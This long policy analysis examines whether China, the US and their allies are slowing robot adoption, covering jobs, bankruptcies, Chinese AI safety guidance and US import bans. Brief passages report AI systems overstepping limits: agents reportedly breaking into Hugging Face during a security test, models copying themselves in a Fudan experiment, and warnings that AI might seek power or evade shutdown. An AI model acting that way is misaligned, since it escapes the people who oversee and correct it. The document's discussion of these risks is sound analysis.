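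On these measures, a country would lose little by giving up humanoids today, because they still do so little useful work. Giving up ordinary industrial robots would do immediate economic harm, since they already weld and assemble a large share of the world's cars and electronics. But humanoids could also become valuable quickly. A government used to a ban that did little harm might then be in the same position as the shogun when foreign ships arrived, already threatened by a rival that had kept the technology.

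### A technology that raises output everywhere

None of these states gave up something that would have made its whole economy more productive. GM crops come closest, but they affect only farming, which is about 1.5% of the EU's economy. A technology that raised all farm output by 22% would add only about 0.3% to the economy. The same improvement in manufacturing, which is about 15% of the economy, would add about 3%, and robots might also work in construction, transport and care.

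Giving up a technology that speeds up growth costs a country even more, because the loss increases every year. If robots added just one percentage point to annual growth, a country that refused them would be about 18% poorer after 20 years than if it had adopted them. Europe's loss on GM crops is small partly because better maize is not expected to speed up growth the way robots could by building more robot factories.

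Imports would protect a country that slowed robotics alone less well than they have protected Europe from the effects of its own crop rules. Consumers could still buy cheap goods made by robots abroad. But the factories would be abroad too, possibly in the country it most feared, so its government could not convert them to military production in a war. Europe can buy its soya from several countries, most of them friendly, whereas nearly all humanoids come from China.

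The historical cases are therefore a better guide to limits on particular machines than to a general ban on robots. A ban on armed humanoids in civilian settings would resemble giving up nuclear shells, since a country with other weapons would lose little by it. A permanent ban on every robot that could replace a worker has no close precedent among these cases. Governments may have avoided such bans because they would be ruinous, or because no earlier machine seemed dangerous enough to justify one, and the historical record alone is not enough to determine which.

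## What slows robot adoption inside China

If China slowed its adoption of robots, another country could slow too without falling as far behind. Chinese leaders have some reasons to slow down. They worry about unemployment, and too many companies make nearly identical humanoids, few of which earn back their price. But Chinese factories still installed 20% more industrial robots in 2025 than in 2024. So far, these problems have mainly determined which robot makers survive, though weak returns have also made humanoids spread more slowly than forecasters expected.

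### Jobs and protests

China has about 300 million rural migrant workers, and more than a quarter of them work in factories. The Chinese government put average urban unemployment at 5.2% in 2025, but the official rate for people aged 16 to 24 who were not students reached 18.9% that August.

Many of these young people are graduates who do not want factory work, so robots are not the main threat to them. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu forecast a record number of graduates in 2026, yet reported about five openings for every qualified robotics technician. Older migrants with little schooling are more at risk. Dorien Emmers, a professor at KU Leuven quoted by Asia Business Daily, says automation has already held down or reduced the wages of low-skilled workers.

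The same article cites a count by China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour rights group, of more than 450 protests in Chinese manufacturing in 2024, the most in ten years. The group partly blamed automation, especially in electronics. But Chinese factory workers often protest over unpaid wages or plants that close or move, so the total does not show how many protests were against robots. The group shut down in 2025, which makes later years harder to compare.

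The best-known dispute over embodied AI began in mid-2024, when a taxi company in Wuhan complained to the city's transport authorities that driverless cars run by the technology company Baidu were taking its drivers' livelihoods. A ride that cost 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary car could cost 4 to 16 yuan in a driverless one. The complaint set off a national argument online, but Baidu kept expanding. Across all its cities, its driverless cars gave about a million rides in the third quarter of 2024 and more than three million in the same quarter of 2025.

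### What the government and the courts have done about jobs

The closest thing to an official limit on robot adoption is the set of guidelines on AI and employment that the State Council, China's cabinet, published on 23 October 2026. They tell officials to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and to manage its "scope, pace, and intensity" in labour-intensive industries, as translated in Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. They also encourage companies to warn workers and give them a buffer period before they lose their jobs, according to 证券时报's *事关AI，国务院办公厅重磅发布* (2026).

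How much this slows robot adoption will depend on which industries officials count as labour-intensive. Clothing makers buy so few robots that limits there would barely affect the national total. Electronics makers also employ many people, and they buy more robots than any other industry, so limits there could have a large effect. But the same guidelines also call for China to push ahead with "AI Plus", its programme for spreading AI through the economy. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a state institute, would go further than the guidelines and regulate job losses that bring society no matching benefit.

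Chinese courts have made it more expensive to dismiss workers and replace them with AI. A company in Guangzhou cut a graphic designer's job, saying AI could do the work. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract with ordinary severance pay if a major change in "objective circumstances", such as a relocation, makes the contract impossible to carry out. The company claimed that AI was such a change.

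The court disagreed, because the company had chosen to reorganise and still needed designers. 央广网's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026) reports that the company had to pay about 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 it had already paid. The judge, Chen Shiyuan, added that the outcome could be different if AI replaced a job in a way the employer could neither foresee nor control.

A Hangzhou court used similar reasoning when it awarded 261,695 yuan to a quality-control supervisor, as 新闻日日睇's *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026) reports. Both cases involved software, but the same reasoning would apply to a welder who lost her job to a robot arm.

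The rulings penalise unlawful dismissal but leave companies free to install the machines. The penalty is normally two months' pay for each year of service. If a robot replaced a worker with five years' service, the company would owe ten months' pay, so the robot would take about ten months longer to pay for itself. The company could avoid the penalty by waiting for workers to retire or by moving them to other work. Meanwhile, Pak (2026) points out in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that the push to adopt AI comes from China's top leaders.

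### Too many robot makers

In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, warned that the humanoid industry could become a bubble. Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) described this as a rare sign of official concern. The agency's spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that China had more than 150 humanoid makers and that a flood of similar products could crowd out research. More than half were start-ups or newcomers from other industries, according to Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025).

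But the agency wanted faster use of humanoids in real workplaces, shared training and testing centres, and rules for how companies enter and leave the industry. It did not propose making fewer robots. If the plan works, China will have more robots, made by fewer companies.

At least 29 Chinese robotics companies have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since the start of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years*. They made all kinds of robots, and one was a maker of swimming-pool cleaners whose customers paid late. Wujing Dynamics reportedly stopped operating eight months after it was founded.

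Investors have become more careful too. Huxiu's *具身机器人，凛冬将至* (2026) reports that Chinese embodied-AI companies raised 31.3 billion yuan in August 2026 but only 4.9 billion in the first half of October. The comparison exaggerates the fall, since the October period is half as long and includes a week-long national holiday, but investors and founders told the site that money was getting harder to raise. Most of the funding goes to the biggest companies. By one count, 20 companies received more than 70% of it in the first half of 2026.

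The surviving robot makers are cutting prices. The research firm GGII expects the average price of a humanoid taller than 1.6 metres to fall from 268,000 yuan in 2026 to 234,000 in 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027*. Lower prices hurt the makers but help factories that want to buy. Wang Han, an investor quoted in 第一财经's *两年近30家机器人公司倒下* (2026), compares the robot companies' failures to those among electric-car makers. China still makes far more electric cars than any other country, despite losing many of those companies.

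### Robots that don't pay for themselves

Many of the failed companies had raised plenty of money but could not make robots that customers wanted to keep. Infore Robotics, once valued at $500 million, won a contract in 2021 worth nearly 90 million yuan to automate a light-bulb workshop in Foshan. A former employee told 第一财经 that her colleagues were in the factory almost every day, trying to get the equipment to work. Two years after the deadline, the line had not passed its final tests. The two companies sued each other, and the court ordered Infore to return 26.9 million yuan and remove its machines at its own expense. In 2025, Infore lost 67 million yuan on revenue of 4.3 million.

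A small factory has to worry about this kind of failure and about its own sales. Suppose it pays 200,000 yuan for a robot arm, including the gripper, safety fence and programming. Each year the arm needs 10,000 yuan of upkeep and replaces one worker who costs 80,000 yuan. It pays for itself in just under three years, or in 16 months if it also replaces a second worker on a night shift. But if orders are so weak that the factory would have needed the one worker for only half the year, the arm takes nearly seven years to pay for itself.

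Weak orders could slow robot adoption in China. Consumer prices did not rise in 2025, factory prices fell by 2.6%, and industry used only about three-quarters of its capacity. Weak orders hurt small firms most. Large firms may respond to falling prices by automating more, since they can keep the machines busy and need to cut costs.

Humanoids are much harder to justify than robot arms. HK01's *泡沫破裂？* (2026) cites estimates by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that buyers worldwide bought about 700 humanoids for production work in 2025 and 1,200 in the first half of 2026. Those 1,200 were less than 6% of all humanoids sold in those six months. At Unitree, one of the two largest makers, manufacturing and similar uses brought in only 2.64% of humanoid revenue in the first three quarters of 2026, while research and education brought in 73.6%. A count in TechNode put industrial and commercial uses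 above 70% of shipments, but it probably included robots that greet customers or perform on stage.

Poor returns have slowed the adoption of humanoids somewhat. GGII now expects Chinese makers to ship just over 50,000 in 2026, down from the more than 60,000 it forecast at the start of the year, and attributes the cut to slow deployment. That would still be about three and a half times as many as in 2025.

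Poor returns will slow adoption less as robots improve. If the 13% price cut that GGII expects were repeated every year and wages rose by 4% a year, a large humanoid would cost two years' pay, the break-even price that MERICS cites, by about 2029. Someone who fears capable robots therefore can't rely on poor returns to limit their adoption.

Fear of unemployment might slow adoption more as humanoids replace more workers. The government can ignore this fear while few humanoids do useful work, but ignoring it would be much harder if they began to replace millions of people.

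### How companies talk about unstaffed plants

Xiaomi often used to call its Changping phone plant a dark factory. All About Industries reports that the company's publicity department now does so "a little less frequently", because many media outlets, especially Western ones, dwell on the jobs such plants might eliminate. This is a small change in public relations. The article mentions no pressure from Beijing and says Xiaomi is building one highly automated factory after another.

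The government's October guidelines promote "human-machine collaboration" in industry, which sounds gentler than replacing workers. A company can use the phrase and still cut most of its jobs, as long as some people remain. If companies stop advertising how few people they employ, foreign governments will find it harder to tell how automated Chinese factories are, even if nothing on the production floor has changed.

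### Fewer workers, rival cities and self-reliance

China's shrinking population makes job losses easier to absorb. The population fell by about 3.4 million in 2025, to 1.405 billion. The number of people aged 16 to 59, now about 850 million, is falling faster, by more than six million a year. In 2025 the government began to raise the retirement age, which for men will go from 60 to 63 over 15 years.

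At the present pace of installation, robots may be doing little more than replacing workers who leave. If the factory workforce shrank at the same rate as the working-age population, 0.8% a year, it would lose about a million of its 122 million workers annually. If each of the 354,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 did the work of three people, together they would replace about a million workers. Factories could then install that many each year without raising total unemployment. This calculation is rough, and a 45-year-old who lost her job in a town with no other factory could still struggle to find work.

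Rising wages also encourage factories to adopt robots. Migrant workers earned nearly 5,000 yuan a month on average in 2024, almost 4% more than the year before. When prices are flat, a rise of that size makes workers noticeably more expensive compared with machines.

Local governments also keep the industry going. Cities compete to attract robot makers for the jobs, taxes and prestige they bring, so each has a reason to support its own companies even if the country has too many. Huxiu reports that educational and research bodies accounted for 55.5% of the embodied-AI projects awarded by tender in the first half of 2026, and government platforms for another 20.6%. Many of these buyers do not need a robot to pay for itself, so they can keep buying when factories will not.

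China's wish for self-reliance makes a deliberate slowdown even less likely. Wübbeke (2026) writes in *Industrial robot installations* that the new Five-Year Plan presents industrial upgrading as a matter of resilience and secure supply as well as competitiveness. A government that sees automation as protection against foreign pressure will probably accept some unemployment and wasted investment in exchange for that protection.

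### What a real slowdown would look like

Chinese robot installations have levelled off before. According to Wübbeke, they jumped by nearly 60% in 2021 to over 268,000, rose modestly in 2022, dipped in 2023 and recovered to 295,000 in 2024. Factories had bought heavily after the pandemic and then needed fewer new robots. A foreign government might have concluded in 2023 that China was slowing down, but installations later reached a record high.

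The number of industrial robots at work in China would keep growing in 2026 even if installations fell by 80% from their 2025 level. The IFR assumes that an industrial robot works for 12 years, so the robots retiring in 2026 are the roughly 57,000 that China installed in 2014.

The reason for a fall would matter as much as its size, because a country that slowed in response would want to know how long China's slowdown was likely to last. Other figures could help to tell the possible causes apart:

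| Cause | Robot installations | Investment in other machinery | Government policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak makers go out of business | Keep rising | Little change | Encourages mergers |
| Factories have too few orders | Fall | Falls too | Adds subsidies to revive demand |
| The government limits robots to protect jobs | Fall, mostly in labour-intensive industries | Holds up | Cuts subsidies, lowers targets or requires permits |

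The evidence so far fits the first row best. Only the last row would resemble restraint, and China could still reverse it once the job market improved. The October 2026 guidelines might be an early step toward restraint, but they came too late to affect the 2025 figures. The IFR normally publishes each year's count the following September, so data for 2027, the first full year under the guidelines, will not appear until autumn 2028. China's monthly robot production figures could give an earlier hint, although they include exports and leave out the imported robots that Chinese factories buy.

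## What Chinese officials and experts say about the risks of autonomous robots

China might also slow its development of robots if its leaders came to see them as dangerous. Chinese officials already write about AI escaping human control, and in November 2026 the Communist Party's main theory journal published a warning that AI might threaten human survival. But officials propose tests, emergency stops and clearer responsibility as remedies. In their main policy texts, they do not ask companies to build fewer robots for the sake of safety.

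How much a warning reveals about Chinese policy depends on who issued it:

| Kind of source | Who issues it | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Legislatures, ministries and some cities | Fines or the loss of a permit |
| Official guidance | Ministries and standards committees | Usually nothing, unless regulators turn it into a rule |
| Party and military publications | Editors who answer to the Party or the army | Nothing, though officials look there for signs of future policy |
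| Scientists' statements | Individuals speaking for themselves | Nothing |

### Binding rules

China has no single national law on AI, and its binding AI rules mostly concern online content. Sheehan and Singer (2025) say in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the main reason for those rules is to control politically sensitive material. The rules largely don't cover a robot that lifts boxes, but ordinary product safety law does.

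Driverless cars are an exception. A Beijing regulation in force since April 2025 requires companies to pass tests and get official approval before running the cars on public roads. Hangzhou, home to several robot makers, brought in its own regulation on embodied robots a month later, but mainly to promote the industry.

On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. For humanoids, these standards could mean tests before sale, new checks after each software update and secure disposal of old machines. They would make robots more expensive to sell, but a company that passed the tests could still make millions of them.

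### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The most influential guidance comes from TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The committee first published its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has updated it every September since.

In version 2.0, released in 2025, the committee wrote that AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire resources by itself, copy itself and seek power. It concluded that AI could end up "vying with humanity for control" (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). It recommended that people keep the final say at critical stages, and that developers install circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

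This passage is about AI in general, but an emergency stop is harder to design for a walking robot than for a chatbot. A fixed arm's brakes can hold it in place when it loses power, but a humanoid that loses power in mid-step falls over, perhaps onto someone. If an AI system were competing for control, it would also try to stop people from reaching the stop button.

The committee had already warned in 2024 that driverless cars, one kind of embodied AI, could endanger people if they made wrong decisions or were attacked. Version 2.0 added five levels for grading such dangers, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on what the system is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. By those criteria, a welding arm that repeats one movement should get a low grade, and a million humanoids running the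 same advanced model a much higher one. Since scale is one of the criteria, a regulator that wanted to limit the number of robots could build on this system.

Version 3.0 keeps the same basic approach, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that companies should build safety into every stage, from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun, whose institute helped write the framework, praised China's use of sandboxes, in which companies can test new products and correct mistakes under supervision.

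Another official, Wang Zhiwei, told CNR that China still needs experts to test regularly for poisoned training data and for back doors in open-source software. If many robot makers used the same open-source component, a back door in it could allow the kind of mass hijacking that Vermeer and colleagues fear.

Chinese guidance can turn into rules quickly. TC260 drafted a list of standards four months after the first framework appeared, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within another nine months. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to convert its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would with similar guidance. A warning about robots in one of these documents could therefore affect manufacturers within a year or two.

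### The Shanghai guidelines for humanoids

The guidelines specifically for humanoids have less authority than TC260's framework. A legal forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai published the *Guidelines for Humanoid Robot Governance* (人形机器人治理导则) in July 2024. Five Shanghai bodies, including the city's law society and a humanoid innovation centre, signed them and follow them voluntarily.

Under Article 19, a robot should follow preset rules and should not change its task or method without authorisation. This requirement suits an old-fashioned robot arm, but interpreted strictly, it would forbid much of what makes embodied AI useful.

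Under Article 22, which covers robots that their users can no longer control, developers should build in a warning system and a background interrupt so that they can stop a robot that may be about to break the law or ethical rules. A developer linked in this way to every robot it had sold could halt a runaway fleet, but a hacker who broke into the link could also halt the fleet.

The drafters also want safety certification, regular inspections and a recurring public report on humanoid safety worldwide. In Articles 10 and 12 they call for investing more in humanoids and putting research to use faster. They evidently expect safety rules to help the industry grow.

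Chinese bodies have taken the same approach in 2026. Besides the new national standards for humanoids, TC260 issued general guidelines in May on the ethics and safety of AI applications. *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that these emphasise human leadership over AI systems. In July, work began in Shanghai on global guidelines for embodied AI in factories. They will cover robots that plan for themselves and work in groups, according to *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026). All of this is guidance rather than law.

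### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the journal of the Party's Central Committee, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance), signed by Qing Yuan. Articles in *Qiushi* have no legal force but carry political weight. Eleven days later, the journal's website reprinted the first part as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (What practical challenges does global AI governance face?).

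Qing lists embodied AI among the technologies whose rapid progress keeps creating new risks. Armies are deploying unmanned weapons that act by themselves, and command software leaves people less time to decide, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Nobody has settled who would be responsible for a war crime. Qing is even more alarmed that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop unintended goals and could even threaten human survival.

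According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. TC260 had written about AI competing with humanity for control a year earlier, so the outlet matters as much as the words. jacquesthibs adds that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase 智能爆发 as a looser "burst" of intelligence rather than runaway self-improvement by AI.

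Qing proposes shared tools for finding risks, emergency plans, red lines, and long-term talks on autonomous weapons, and says countries should first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief. Qing also wants governments to leave industry room to experiment, and compares AI to a fine horse that people must learn to ride. The website's extract includes the essay's warnings but leaves out the half containing these proposals.

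An earlier commentary on the same website, by Zhong Yan, was more explicit about slowing down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Zhong compared the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong insisted that people must not respond by refusing to develop or use AI, and said leading companies should instead proceed with caution and set clear limits on what AI agents may decide. The three experts Zhong named in describing the debate over whether AI could escape control, Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, all work outside China.

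In a September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, put threats to social stability first, such as deepfakes and foreign influence operations, and cyberattacks second. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that he did not mention human extinction, and that China had just dismissed Silicon Valley's fears of AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering". Two months later, *Qiushi* printed a similar fear, so Chinese leaders may not have settled on a single view.

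### Robot soldiers

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has an obvious interest in humanoids, which could in principle climb stairs, drive vehicles and fire weapons designed for people. It already uses simpler legged robots. During an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese troops displayed robot dogs with rifles on their backs.

In July 2025, writers in the army newspaper *PLA Daily* called for research into the ethics and law of using humanoids in war. They warned that faulty robots could kill indiscriminately or by accident, which would bring legal charges and moral condemnation. They noted that an armed humanoid breaks the first of science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being. But instead of keeping humanoids out of war, they suggested updating Asimov's laws to say that military robots should obey people and promptly stop using excessive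 force. The writers doubted that humanoids would fully replace soldiers or other unmanned weapons.

Such commentary shows what Chinese officers may discuss in public, but it isn't military doctrine. China's position at the United Nations has more authority, and it would allow many kinds of armed robots. In 2018 Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They also defined these weapons very narrowly, requiring among other things that they be impossible to stop once started. The ban would therefore not cover a robot soldier that people could switch off.

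### What scientists think

Some of China's best-known computer scientists worry openly about losing control of AI. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western scientists in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In October 2025 both men signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The proposed prohibition concerns AI models and would not restrict robot factories.

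Zhang has proposed registering each robot to a person or company that would be responsible for what it does. The unique identifiers in China's draft humanoid standards could serve this purpose.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction because people had not found a way to stop it from exploiting their weaknesses. AI might not need robots to cause extinction in this way.

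An experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai shows why the red line on copying matters. In December 2024 Pan Xudong and colleagues told two AI models to copy themselves and gave them the software tools to do it. One succeeded in half of the trials and the other in nine out of ten. The copies still ran on computers that people had built and powered, so the models were far from being able to maintain themselves. Concern about copying like this would be a reason to limit software first, while limits on robots would address the further worry that AI could build and power its own computers.

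Other Chinese researchers, at Tsinghua University, report in a 2025 glossary of AI risk that Chinese writing had no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. They distinguish between a machine failing to operate as people intend and people losing the ability to direct it. Either can happen without the other. A robot with a broken sensor may wander off its route while its operator can still stop it, whereas a hijacked robot may work perfectly but follow the hijacker's commands instead of the operator's.

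Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains officials, wants engineers to plan for an AI "Chernobyl" by setting safety thresholds, designing for the worst case and adding backups. After the Chernobyl accident, governments kept the nuclear industry running under stricter safety rules.

Scepticism about AI's progress is also common. Zhu Songchun, who directs an AI institute in Beijing, has long compared systems that learn by imitating data to parrots, and thinks real intelligence would look more like a crow that works out how to crack a nut. If he is right, today's models are further from taking over than their makers suggest. Sheehan says China's political leaders have never shared the American habit of reading every advance as a step towards AGI. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), which quotes him, also quotes Martin Chorzempa, an economist who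 thinks Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe. He says they expect to borrow American work on keeping AI under control. They would have less to borrow for robots, because the Physical AI Safety Institute found almost no dedicated funding for the safety of general-purpose robot models.

Even people who dislike where AI is heading may see no point in stopping alone. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged his company's training runs, other companies' models would still improve and end his career. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu felt he had no choice but to join the race. Americans who oppose slowing alone make much the same argument about China.

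### Could the warnings lead to a slowdown?

A sceptic can read much of this as diplomacy. Qing Yuan attacks unilateral export controls and exclusive groups of countries, and praises the World AI Cooperation Organization that China launched in Shanghai in 2026. If AI threatens everyone, it is harder for the United States to justify refusing to cooperate with China or sell it chips. The essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. TC260 publishes English translations of its framework and says it created the first version partly to implement a Chinese diplomatic initiative.

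Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 mainly guides Chinese officials and developers, and they mostly reject the view that it was aimed at foreigners. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, and China promoted a separate plan for spreading AI at the UN General Assembly a week later. The first framework also led to standards that Chinese companies had to deal with, which would be unexpected if it had been written for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 may give real weight to talk of safety that had been largely symbolic.

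These fears may be sincere without leading to a slowdown. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), thinks the greatest challenge may be that technology moves much faster than governance. A government could close that gap by slowing the technology, but Qing Yuan would use AI to speed up governance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in January 2026 that industry needs a "safety core" inside its "development flywheel" to grow well. The only recent official text that tells officials to manage the pace of AI in some industries is the October 2026 employment guidelines, which are about jobs.

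Chinese leaders would also give up an unusual amount by slowing robots. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge gradually from machines that learn in the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden leap in software. If the Chinese scientists are right, slowing robots would also slow AI, in the area where China's factories give it an advantage. People who fear human-level AI could see that as a reason to slow robots.

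China is looking for more work for robots, including equipment maintenance, whereas a government that feared AI would stop needing people would probably start by keeping robots away from power stations, data centres and robot factories. If China's leaders decided to limit robots, a registry of robots and a system for grading their risks would give them much of what they needed to enforce the limit.

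## How the United States and its allies have responded to China's lead

The United States restricts robots more sharply than China does, but only robots made abroad. Since July 2026, companies have needed a special exemption to sell new foreign models of humanoids and other mobile robots in the United States, and the government hopes this will lead to more robots being built at home. Japan, South Korea and the European Union are also paying for more robots. No government appears to have limited robots because it feared losing control of AI.

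The table lists the main measures since 2024 and their likely effects on how many robots a country uses and where companies make them.

| Date | Measure | Robot use | Where robots are made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | US manufacturers may apply to import some Chinese factory machinery without extra tariffs | Slightly faster | No change |
| January 2025 | US rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars | Slightly slower for driverless cars | Moves out of China |
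| April 2025 | South Korean humanoid programme | Faster | More in South Korea |
| October 2025 | EU plan to spread AI through industry | Faster | More in Europe |
| December 2025 | US ban on new foreign drones | Slower at first | Meant to move to the US |
| April 2026 | Japanese budget for AI and robots | Faster | More in Japan |
| July 2026 | US ban on new foreign mobile robots | Slower at first | Meant to move to the US |
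| August 2026 | US tariffs on drones | Slower at first | Meant to move to the US |
| October 2026 | US trade talks on factory robots and machinery | None yet | None yet |

### The ban on new foreign robots

Almost every electronic device needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, before anyone can sell it in the United States. The FCC does not authorise equipment on its Covered List, a list of security risks. On 28 July 2026 it added all "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the ban applies only to new models. Shops can still import and sell models the FCC approved earlier, and the ban does not apply to purchases by federal agencies.

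According to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a covered robot moves over the ground, works at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any dock. It also has a sensor, a network connection and software that controls it. That software can include an AI model, whether it runs on the robot or elsewhere. Humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse vehicles and many robot vacuum cleaners qualify, but fixed factory arms do not.

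A robot is exempt from the ban if it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of the total cost of its parts, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allies don't qualify as American, so a humanoid assembled in Texas from Japanese gears and South Korean batteries could still legally be treated as foreign.

Makers of foreign robots can ask the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, for an exemption, but they must apply by 1 January 2028. They must disclose where their parts and software come from and state how many people they will hire in the United States, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest. In effect, they can sell their robots if they agree to build a robot factory. A company that breaks its promises can lose the exemption and the right to apply for another.

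American officials told Reuters that a ban on new Chinese robots and inverters would protect the country's AI build-out from Chinese interference and bring manufacturing home (*Trump administration to ban new Chinese robots and inverters*, 2026). A month earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told executives at a private meeting that "we don't want state subsidized robotics attacking us in America", according to a Politico report cited in AsiaOne's *US Commerce Secretary signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* describes the ban mainly as a security measure, but adds that it gives American manufacturers a "protected commercial market".

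In the short run, the ban probably slows robotics in the United States. Because most humanoids come from China, American buyers lose access to most new models, including the cheapest. Researchers may lose access too, because the FCC has proposed cutting the number of foreign robots that can be imported for research and development from 4,000 to 40 (K&L Gates, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, 2026). Forty robots would be enough for most safety laboratories, but a university studying how large fleets fail might need more.

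In October 2026 the FCC for the first time allowed hardware changes to a previously approved foreign robot, according to *Covered List Roundup* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. This is probably the waiver for foreign-made factory robots that the chipmaker Intel received, as reported in TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. If the goal were to keep AI dependent on people, chip plants would be among the most important places to keep robots out of.

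### The Section 232 case

Fixed factory arms, which do far more work today than humanoids, fall under a separate inquiry. The Commerce Department opened it on 2 September 2025 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The inquiry also covers computer-controlled machining centres, grinders, presses, industrial furnaces, laser cutters and other machines, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

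The department had 270 days, until the end of May 2026, to deliver its report, according to White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery*. President Trump responded on 28 October with a White House proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026). It says that he received the report within the previous 90 days, which means the report was at least two months late.

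Trump accepted a finding that robot imports "threaten to impair the national security". The reasoning was that the United States needs robots to build aircraft, tanks and munitions, that American companies don't make enough of them, and that some foreign parts have serious cybersecurity flaws (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*).

He set no tariff, but told Lutnick and the US Trade Representative to negotiate with trading partners of their choice and report within 180 days, by 26 April 2027. If the talks fail, he may impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or create a programme that rewards investment in American production. Ash Sharma of the research firm Interact Analysis sees the decision as a sign of where policy is heading rather than as an immediate tariff on robots, according to the Taiwanese site yam News.

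Until then, the effect on robot numbers could be positive or negative. Manufacturers who expect a tariff next summer have a reason to order robots now, while those who hope for a subsidy on American robots have a reason to wait.

### Taxing the machines that factories need

The administration wants more factories in the United States, but a tariff on robots and machine tools would make those factories more expensive to equip.

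Suppose an American firm buys an imported robot arm for $50,000 and spends another $100,000 on the gripper, safety fence and programming. If the arm saves it $50,000 a year, it pays for itself in three years. A 25% tariff on the arm would add $12,500 and extend that by three months, which would hardly slow anyone. But the inquiry also covers the factory's other machines. A plant that imported $40 million worth of them would pay $10 million more, while a competitor in Canada or Mexico could buy the same machines without the American tariff. Some firms would therefore build their plants there instead.

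The tariff would work if American suppliers took over the orders, but many would first have to learn to make the machines. Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, finds that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion worth of machine tools it used in 2025. It makes plenty of everyday machines and imports the precise ones. For some of these, such as the grinders that finish small gears, Sun could not confirm that any American company builds them in volume. A tariff on those machines would raise their price for years before American companies made an alternative.

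According to figures in the proclamation, American companies made about $86 billion worth of this equipment in 2024 (EconoTimes, *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open*, 2026), while shipments of manufactured goods came to $7.1 trillion. A tariff would therefore protect an industry about 1% of the size of the manufacturing sector that would help pay for it.

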